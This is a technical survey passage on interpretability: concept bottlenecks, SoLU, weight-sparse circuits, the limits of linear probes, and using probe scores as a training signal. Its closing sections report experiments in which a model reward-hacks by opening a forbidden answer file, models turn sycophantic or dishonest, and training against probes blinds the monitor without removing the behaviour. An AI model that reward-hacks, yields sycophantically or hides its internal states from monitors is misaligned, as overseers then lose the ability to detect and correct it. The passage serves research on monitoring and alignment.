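The known features are a weighted sum of vectors for the most active named concepts. The unknown features represent other content, and ε is a small correction. Since the final layer is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. If "football" contributes 2.0 to the score for "goal", other named concepts 0.5, the unknown features 1.0 and the correction 0.1, the score is 3.6. Removing "football" just before the final layer lowers the score to 1.6.

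A linear probe offers no such guarantee, because the output may not depend on the direction the probe reads. But the exact sum covers only the last step. The transformer that decides which concepts are active has most of the model's weights, and nothing in its design makes it easier to interpret. Guide Labs say they do not claim to make the entire model understandable. The unknown features also act as a side channel. A concept's name can also be incomplete even when its contribution is exact. The technical report gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, and calls this leakage.

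Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Because the models differ in many other ways, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the concept layer. Guide Labs tested that effect more directly by training language models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and produced more of their output through the concepts rather than the correction.

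Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, go further and argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability results from how people design models. They report that language models built to meet their conditions matched equivalent ordinary ones. One condition is that the concepts should determine the output. Steerling-8B does not meet this condition if only its named concepts count, because its unknown features can change the output while the named concepts stay the same.

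### Softmax linear units

In 2022, Anthropic researchers tried to make a language model's units easier to interpret without naming concepts in advance. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of neurons that process each token separately. Many of these neurons respond to several unrelated things. A possible explanation, called superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so they encode many features as patterns across several neurons.

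Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function, the nonlinear function a layer applies to its weighted sums. The usual one treats each neuron separately. Theirs, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax output, so putting a feature on one neuron preserves more of its strength than spreading it across several. For example, the vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2. SoLU turns the first into about (1.42, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which has length 0.5.

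SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size, directly after SoLU. The resulting models, with up to 50 billion weights, performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

To test interpretability, three of the researchers looked at text passages that strongly activated randomly chosen neurons, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% with the ordinary activation function to about 60% with SoLU. In the largest model, which had 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

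But the normalization that restored performance may also have let superposition back in. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, but if no stronger feature is present, normalization scales it up again. Elhage and colleagues hand-sorted about a thousand examples for one neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after normalization than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that the neurons people could interpret carried only part of the computation, and that the rest was in small activations that were easy to overlook and arguably harder to study than in an ordinary model.

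Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. A neuron can have a clear meaning when it is strongly active but still respond weakly to many other things, especially if the network has been designed to make strong activations clear.

Anthropic then turned to analyzing networks after training. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoder can have many more features than the model has neurons, so it does not require each neuron to have a single meaning. It also leaves the original model unchanged.

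### Networks with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) returned to changing the model itself, but restricted its weights instead of its activation function. If each neuron has only a few connections, the network has a harder time spreading a concept over many neurons, and a person can more easily trace what each neuron does.

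They trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also limited activations, but more mildly, leaving about one in four nonzero.

Next they looked for circuits, the parts of a model that perform a particular task. A circuit consists of nodes and the nonzero weights that connect them. Each node is a neuron or another single value that a layer reads, computes or writes. They wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. To find a small circuit for each task, they trained an on-off switch for every node, with a loss that combined errors on the task and the number of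 nodes left on. Switching a node off fixed it at its average value on ordinary code, which removed any information it carried about the particular input.

In Gao and colleagues' tests, the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the tasks. The model could still do the task when every node outside the circuit was fixed at its average, but it did much worse when only the circuit's nodes were removed. The researchers acknowledge that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require stricter ones.

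The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark comes next.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. If this explanation is right, the model should close too few brackets in long lists, because the extra tokens lower the average. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. Among 40 tokens, the same two brackets give 0.05, so the model would wrongly close only one. Gao and colleagues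 found that the full model did fail on long nested lists. So did ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that they use a similar method.

Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on code. For a model of fixed total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. However, Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

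A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as an ordinary model of equal ability. Computer chips multiply full matrices much more efficiently than they skip scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones, so they do not expect anyone to build the most capable models this way.

The constraint applies throughout the network, unlike in Steerling-8B. The main exception, a full table that adjusts the next token's score based only on the previous token, is easy to interpret. A network with few connections can still be only partly explained. The researchers studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. Even in the circuit for strings, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses nine. In more complex circuits, some concepts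 were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

A sparse model could also help explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

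### How clear ordinary neurons already are

The benefit of these constraints depends on how interpretable networks are without them. About 35% of the ordinary neurons that Elhage and colleagues examined already seemed to have a clear meaning, although work on SoLU and weight-sparse models started from the view that ordinary neurons mix unrelated concepts. One of the three researchers, who was stricter about weak activations, found a clear meaning in about 20% of ordinary neurons and about 60% of those with SoLU.

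Someone who spends only a minute or two on each neuron may miss a meaning that a longer analysis would find, or accept one that a longer analysis would rule out. SoLU may also not be the only cause of the gain. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the one with SoLU.

Weight sparsity also simplifies the connections between units. Even if every neuron in an ordinary model had a clear meaning, each would still have thousands of connections to others. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones.

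Concept bottlenecks have a different advantage because their designers choose the concepts. An ordinary neuron may have one clear function that doesn't interest a doctor or an overseer, and the concept they care about may not have its own neuron.

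## What a probe result shows after training for readability

In a concept bottleneck without a side channel, the answer can depend on the input only through the readable units. Nothing guarantees this for a concept that a probe finds in an ordinary network, or for one that an auxiliary loss like RECAP's keeps readable. Experiments show that even in models not trained for readability, a probe's ability to read a property is weak evidence that the model uses it, though researchers have often made this inference.

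### Control tasks

Control tasks show how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorization. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) built one for part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be an adverb. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

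| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but was much better at memorizing. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may mean only that individual words are easier to recognize there.

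*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task gives it one fixed tag, so the best model for the task is a pure memorizer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how few bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations. Both papers try to separate the probe's contribution from the representation's, but neither tests whether the rest of the model uses the property.

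### Properties the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task where a property could not help, then checked whether a probe could still find it. The networks read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. For one training set, the researchers kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. They trained a second network on an equal number of ordinary pairs. They also made training sets in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

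The table gives probe accuracy for one type of network. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. These probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so they were not linear.

| Property | Ordinary training data | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In networks trained on the full dataset, starting from random word vectors lowered probe accuracy for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random starting vectors, the probe did better than chance when tense was constant in training, with 63.1% accuracy compared to 63.8% with ordinary data.

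Networks can encode a property that their task doesn't require. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on an artificial task, deciding whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted an irrelevant "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks encoded the "c" less reliably but did the task equally well, so spare capacity may be part of the reason networks encode irrelevant properties.

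### Removing what a probe can read

A more direct test is to remove the property and see whether the model's output changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They fitted a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used from the representation, and fitted another probe to what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered representation.

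Removing directions can do damage regardless of what they encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's word accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
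| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe was 85% accurate at identifying where phrases start, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Removing part of speech lowered it by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage.

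Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, but six is too few to estimate a correlation well. The test also covers only BERT's final representation, so earlier layers may already have used phrase boundaries. These figures are for words that BERT could see. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing phrase ends lowered BERT's accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%, so phrase boundaries may matter slightly for the task BERT was trained on.

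In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, which they told to answer deceptively when judging statements true or false. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 16,384 features. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, it adds fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the score of a probe with weights w. They ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each one. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

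Removing features that were high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily changed it on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. Removing the features that only the probe weighted heavily changed the probe's own score the most.

Part of this gap comes from ranking features by direction alone, which ignores how strongly each is active. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score changed 17.6% of answers. A probe can therefore help find what a model uses, but its weights alone are not a reliable way to identify it.

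### Why easy features stand out

Even when a model uses two features equally, one can be far more prominent in the representation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which extends XOR to four inputs. Each feature determined one output, and the networks learned both perfectly.

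Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%. The two directions with the most variance showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. But adding or subtracting the hard feature's direction could reverse the network's answer for that feature without affecting the other, so the network was using the weak signal. Reversing the answer also took a smaller change for the hard feature than for the easy one.

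Networks learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to explain more variance. The gap in variance narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first. The gap also arises because a network can compute XOR through several different intermediate steps, which spreads the hard feature's variance over more patterns. It disappeared when they trained the hard feature first and also counted all of these patterns. Features present in 10% of examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. In one experiment with images, ResNets represented shape more strongly than color, although color was easier to learn.

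A linear probe could read both features in the last hidden layer, because the network's own output layer is linear. But a probe trained on few examples, or with a strong penalty on large weights, would tend to do better on the feature with more variance. Researchers who look for the strongest signals in a network could therefore miss much of what it computes. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so a system can use information at every step without ever representing it in readable form.

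### How readability training changes the evidence

A probe result is evidence of use only if the concept is more likely to be decodable when the model uses it than when it doesn't. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of use after a positive result = odds before × P(decodable | used) / P(decodable | unused)

Suppose, for illustration, that in ordinary models a concept is decodable with probability 0.9 if the model uses it and 0.3 if it does not. Suppose also that training the model to keep the concept readable raises both probabilities to 0.99. In the table, the prior odds that the model uses the concept are even.

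| Training | Decodable if used | Decodable if unused | Odds of use after a positive probe | Odds after a negative probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 to 1 | 1 to 7 |
| For readability | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Before readability training, a positive probe result triples the odds that the network uses the concept, raising the probability from 50% to 75%. After training, a positive result leaves the probability at 50%, because the concept would be readable whether or not the network used it. If training had a weaker effect, so that the probability of a positive result was 0.99 when the network used the concept and 0.60 when it didn't, a positive result would still multiply the odds by 1.65. For tense in the networks of Ravichander and colleagues, this factor may have been close to 1 even without readability training, since the probe did equally well whether or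 not tense could help with the task.

The training could also make the model more likely to use the concept, but the probe cannot show whether it did. With RECAP, Dingeto found almost no change in behavior after replacing activations at the supervised layer.

This matters less if the probe is the application. Someone who fits a linear classifier to an image encoder to recognize birds needs the classifier to be right, but doesn't need the encoder's original output to have used the same information. The same is true of a monitor that only has to detect what a text contains. A RECAP probe can correctly detect that a word occurred in the text even if the model never uses that word.

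### Three claims and how to test them

Suppose a probe on a customer-service model reports that a customer is angry. This could support three different claims.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The customer's message expresses anger. | Apply an independent probe to new data. |
| The model has computed that the customer is angry. | Compare with an untrained control. |
| The model's reply depends on the anger. | Intervene on the activations. |

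For the first claim, the probe has to be independent of any classifier trained together with the model, and the new messages should differ from those used to fit the probe. In RECAP's unbalanced 512-word version, for example, the jointly trained classifiers' loss fell, but new probes found nothing. A probe may also stop working after the model is trained further, even if that training targets only the model's behavior.

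In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for four concepts, including ambition and envy. They generated pairs of short texts with the same sentence structure, one with the concept and one without, so that structure would not reveal the label. In a longer story, the ambition probe's output rose when the text implied ambition and fell afterward. The researchers describe such probes as a way to track what a model is "thinking" about, but correct labels on new text show only that the text contains the concept.

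### What else a probe's score responds to

A probe that labels new text correctly may still measure more than one thing. Suppose a probe for good service in restaurant reviews gives one point for good service and half a point for good food. Reviews with good service score 1 or 1.5, and the others score 0 or 0.5. The AUROC is 1.0, the same as for a probe that measures only service. But rewriting only the sentence about the food changes the score by half the usual difference between reviews with good and bad service.

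Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured how common this is in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each of four settings paired a target concept with another attribute that should not affect the score. Klein fitted 70 probes per setting, using three standard methods at seven depths. In the main experiment, the target and the other attribute matched in 90% of the training examples, as when good service usually goes with good food.

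The test changed only the other attribute in a text and measured how far the probe's score moved. People had written the edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the rest. Klein kept an edit only if two other checks by language models found the target unchanged and the edit passed further checks on fluency and meaning. Replacing neutral words with synonyms served as a placebo.

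The table gives the average change in score as a share of the average score difference between the two target classes. A value of 0 means no net change, and 1 means the edit moved the score as much as changing the target class would. The ranges cover only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best in that setting. The best AUROC was at least 0.966 in every setting.

| Target | Other attribute | Qwen | Gemma |
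|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of service | Quality of food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation, such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | First person, such as "I" | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

On biographies, two probes could be equally accurate while changing the person's gender moved one probe's score over four times as far as the other's. Higher AUROC did not reliably go with lower sensitivity. Among the more accurate probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings and models. Placebo edits typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06.

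The probe's training examples were the main cause. Negation is about twice as common in ordinary negative reviews as in positive ones, while the first person is equally common in both. Yet when Klein made each attribute match the target in 90% of the training examples, probes became at least as sensitive to the first person as to negation. When the attribute was equally common in both target classes, most of the consistent effect disappeared. In restaurant reviews, however, food edits still moved individual scores up or down, typically by 0.25.

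Better probe selection also helped. Klein chose probes by their AUROC on development examples where the target and the other attribute disagreed, such as reviews of good service and bad food. For biographies in Qwen, this lowered gender sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.13 and reduced AUROC by only 0.001. When the candidates also included probes that first removed the directions associated with gender, sensitivity fell to 0.03. The method needs labels for the other attribute, so it can't protect against attributes nobody thought to check.

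Two further language models judged 12% to 22% of a sample of the accepted negation edits to be faulty, for example because the opinion had changed. Klein used models whose weights did not change. If a developer instead used the same skewed labels to train a model for readability, the model could learn to represent the mixture as if it were the concept. A new probe fitted to those labels would then appear to confirm that the training had worked, which is a reason to test the probe on examples where the two attributes disagree.

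### Whether the model computed the concept

A probe can sometimes read a concept that the model did nothing to compute. In the experiment with 32 inputs, a linear probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, because the random weights had passed it on from the input. So a probe's success after training was not evidence that the network had learned the feature.

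Abdelwahab and colleagues instead compared later layers of Llama-3-8B with the model's representations before the first transformer layer, where each token is represented separately. Probes on the last token were close to chance there and did much better after every later layer. The layers must therefore have brought in information from earlier tokens, but showing how much of this the model had learned to do would require a comparison with an untrained network.

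A second control for a model trained to be readable is an otherwise identical model trained without the added loss. Comparing the two shows whether the ordinary task alone makes the concept readable. On Pythia-160M, new probes detected the chosen words well above chance even without RECAP, so the added loss accounts for only part of their readability.

### Whether the output depends on it

Only an intervention tests the third claim directly, and its result can also mislead. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained models on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply each bracket was nested, even in unfamiliar kinds of sequence, but removing the directions they used barely changed the models' behavior. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemma, where a probe could read a variable but pushing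 the activations along its direction did not control the output.

A null result like these applies only to the directions the researchers changed. Readability training could make this limit more important by adding a second copy of a concept. Suppose the reply depends on one activation that represents the customer's anger, and the added loss creates another that a probe can easily read. Erasing the second would leave the reply unchanged, even though the reply depends on the anger. Repeatedly fitting a probe and removing the direction it finds, as Elazar and colleagues did, would find the first copy if it is linear, but could miss it if it is stored nonlinearly.

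An intervention can confirm that a readable concept affects the output, but it cannot rule out that the model has another, less readable way to produce the same behavior. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the contributions of others, making that feature look like the only cause. Researchers also tend to choose what to intervene on using tools that favor prominent features.

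## Using probe scores as a training signal

RECAP trains a language model so that a probe can correctly read chosen content. Developers can also use a probe to change how a model behaves. For example, they can add the score from a probe that detects harmful text to the training loss, so that training pushes the score down.

RECAP's loss falls when the probe's answers become more accurate, whereas a loss that discourages harmful text falls whenever the probe's score does. Training on the second kind of loss can therefore stop the probe from detecting the behavior without stopping the behavior itself. Researchers disagree about whether to train models this way, but several experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how it affects the behavior and the probe.

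### Two routes from the score to the model

Suppose a model writes text x with probability p(x), and a probe on the model's activations gives that text a score s(x). Both numbers depend on the model's weights. The average score is Σ p(x)s(x), and its gradient with respect to the weights is

Σ s(x)∇p(x) + Σ p(x)∇s(x)

The first sum comes from changing which texts the model writes. The second comes from changing the score of a given text.

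For example, suppose a model answers a request harmfully 40% of the time, with a probe score of 2, and harmlessly 60% of the time, with a score of −1. The average score is 0.2. If the model answers harmfully only 10% of the time, the average falls to −0.7. It also falls to −0.7 if the model still answers harmfully 40% of the time but the harmful answer's score drops to −0.25, so the average alone doesn't show which change occurred.

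A developer can use the score as a reward. The model writes several texts, the probe scores each one, and reinforcement learning makes the low-scoring texts more likely. This treats each score as a fixed number, so it uses only the first sum. Alternatively, the developer can pass gradients through the probe into the activations, and then into the weights that compute them. This adds the second sum and directly changes how the model represents a text.

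Even with the reward method, the score of a given text can drift over a long training run, because the model's activations change as it learns. A developer can prevent this by scoring the model's text with a fixed probe on a frozen copy of the original model.

### Five levels of monitoring

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, compared these options in several language-model experiments, and tried a related method on image classifiers. They also asked how much an overseer would have to change the original monitor to keep detecting a concept after training. They defined five levels, each allowing a larger change than the one before:

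| Level | Monitor | What it shows if it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | The concept is still readable in the original way |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The concept is linearly decodable there, perhaps along another direction |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer still contains the information in some form |
| 4 | A new probe at a different layer | The model represents the concept somewhere |
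| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | The concept is detectable from outside the model |

Moving from level 2 to level 3 enlarges V, the class of permitted readers in Xu and colleagues' definition of usable information. Level 5 gives no information about what is readable inside the trained model. A failure at level 1 matters less if a new linear probe works, but to train one, the overseer has to know that the old probe has stopped working and collect fresh activations from labeled examples.

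Fel and colleagues work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability software and so has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability is useful in training. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about a possible acquisition or partnership.

### Four outcomes in an image classifier

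The image experiment used photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. The network was DINOv2 with a small classifier on top. In the training set, every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so the network could fit the labels equally well using the bird or the background. Fel and colleagues measured accuracy for each of the four combinations of bird and background and reported the lowest, which was 51.6% after ordinary training.

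They estimated a background direction v by averaging the difference between the activations for the same birds on water and on land. Then they penalized the classifier's reliance on that direction. The simplest penalty is

(∇f(h) · v)²

where f is the score for a class. If f = 3a + 2b, where a represents the bird and b is the activation along v, the gradient along v is 2 and the penalty is 4. It reaches zero only if f ignores b. Another version multiplies this penalty by b², so the encoder can also bring it to zero by making b zero. Unlike a probe-based loss, these penalties do not require the background score itself to fall, but they do send gradients into the representation. Applied at the last layer, penalties of this general kind raised the lowest accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%.

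Fel and colleagues found that with the simplest penalty, the original direction still detected the background almost perfectly, even though the classifier had largely stopped using it. When they penalized only the original direction throughout training, the background moved to a new direction. Recomputing v during training countered this. With the version of the penalty that includes b², the representations of land and water scenes merged for each kind of bird, and even a nonlinear probe could not detect the background.

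LEACE, an older method tested for comparison, removes linearly readable information by making two groups' average activations equal. After training with LEACE at an earlier layer, the original probe's AUROC for the background was 0.44 and a new linear probe's was 0.59, but a nonlinear probe could still read the background, with an AUROC above 0.98. For example, suppose an activation is 1 or −1 equally often for land, and 3 or −3 equally often for water. Both averages are zero and a linear score ranks the groups no better than chance, but squaring the activation separates them perfectly. In DINOv2, linear probes could read the background again two layers later.

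### A forbidden file

Fel and colleagues next studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. In the prompt, they gave only a range containing the target and told the model not to open a separate file that contained the exact number.

A correct answer on attempt n earned a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, so a model that knew the target could earn the full reward of 1 on its first try. It could learn the target by opening the file or by noticing that the target was always the lowest number in the range. "Honest" solving here means only that the model did not open the file.

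Fel and colleagues based the penalty on a direction v that distinguishes forbidden from permitted actions. In one version, they fitted a probe to the original model's own attempts. In another, they used synthetic coding examples from the research behind Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), which reported probes that detect such cheating. They took each attempt's highest score at any token and calculated how many standard deviations it was from the average for its group of 32 attempts. They then subtracted up to 0.4 times that number from the reward. For example, if a group's average is 2 and its standard deviation is 0.5, an attempt that scores 3 is two standard deviations above average. With the maximum multiplier of 0.4, the penalty lowers its reward from 1 to 0.2.

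The table shows the share of attempts in which the model opened the file and the share it solved honestly. The chess columns are for puzzles with a similar forbidden file. The models were not trained on these puzzles.

| Training | Peeking, arithmetic | Honest, arithmetic | Peeking, chess | Honest, chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.15 | – | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Task reward only | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
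| With penalty from the model's own activations | near 0 | 0.96–0.98 | at most 0.004 | 0.48–0.60 |
| With penalty from a separate frozen model | near 0 | 0.96–0.98 | at most 0.004 | 0.71 |

Without the penalty, the model learned within ten updates to open the file almost every time. With the penalty, peeking nearly disappeared over the same period. Replacing v with a random direction did not help, so the information in v mattered. Discarding the attempts in which the model peeked is simpler and needs no probe, but it worked in only one of three runs.

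To test the monitor, Fel and colleagues ran attempts written by the original model through each trained model and applied the probe to the new activations. They used the original model's attempts because the trained models hardly ever peeked. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on forbidden and permitted actions. Guessing gets 0.5.

| How the score entered training | Original probe | New linear probe |
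|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.98 | – |
| With gradients through the score | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| As a reward only | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

All of these models had stopped peeking, so a good behavioral result did not guarantee that the old monitor still worked. Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the probe's threshold. If the scores of forbidden and permitted actions had shifted down together, an unchanged threshold would miss many forbidden actions even if the probe still ranked them above permitted ones. The figures do not show how much of the drop came from such a shift and how much from worse ranking.

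### Sycophancy that no single example shows

A penalty on individual texts works only if some of those texts show the unwanted behavior. This was a problem when Fel and colleagues tried to prevent sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer because the user objects.

One study examined OLMo 3, an open language model, during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Earlier research had found that this stage made OLMo 3 much more sycophantic. Yet a language model acting as a judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training answers, and more often in rejected answers than in preferred ones.

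This may be because the preferred answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a much smaller, far less sycophantic one. Training on many such pairs could teach general differences between the two models, including sycophancy, even when no single pair contains a visible example of it.

Fel and colleagues penalized how strongly the model's preference between two answers relied on a sycophancy direction. They had first checked that this direction affects behavior. Adding or subtracting it could change the rate at which the model abandoned its answer from 90% to zero.

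With the penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and the model kept nearly all the benchmark gains. Removing suspicious examples or penalizing individual answers gave no better trade-off than training more gently. The method also worked on models with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters.

The original direction's AUROC for sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new linear probe scored 1.0 throughout. But the test was easy, because every sycophantic reply came from one of five templates, such as "I stand corrected", and every firm reply came from one of five others. The probe could separate them by their wording, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it would detect subtler sycophancy.

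### Frozen and updated probes

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) used gradients through probes to make two models less harmful. The models were a version of Llama 3 8B from which the researchers had removed the tendency to refuse, and Mistral 7B, whose developers had not trained it to refuse.

They first fitted a probe to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. The model then answered new prompts, and for each token of its answer the probe contributed a loss of

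max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score and positive scores indicate harm. A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5, one with −0.4 adds 0.6, and anything at −1 or below adds nothing. A second loss kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original. No example showed the model what a good answer to a harmful request would be.

Training against a frozen probe reduced the probe loss to zero, but the answers remained harmful. Every model stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how useful an answer would be to someone seeking to do harm. Harmfulness fell much further when Libon and colleagues updated the probe after every change to the model, using the same labeled answers but the current model's activations.

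They traced the frozen probe's failure to a shift in the scores of both harmful and harmless answers. Suppose harmful answers average 1 and harmless ones −1. If both fall by 2.5, the averages become −1.5 and −3.5. The probe now labels nearly everything harmless, although the two groups are as far apart as before. A new probe with a different threshold could separate them again. Updated probes also had to rotate by up to about 90° from their original direction.

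Libon and colleagues used the same approach to make Qwen3-14B more honest. They tested it on MASK, which establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say otherwise. The share of honest results rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe at each layer, and to 0.75 with 16 per layer, where the loss applied if any of them detected dishonesty. Average performance on ordinary benchmarks stayed about the same.

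New linear probes could still read both concepts in the models trained against updated probes.

| Model and concept | New probe, original model | New probe, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.85–0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |

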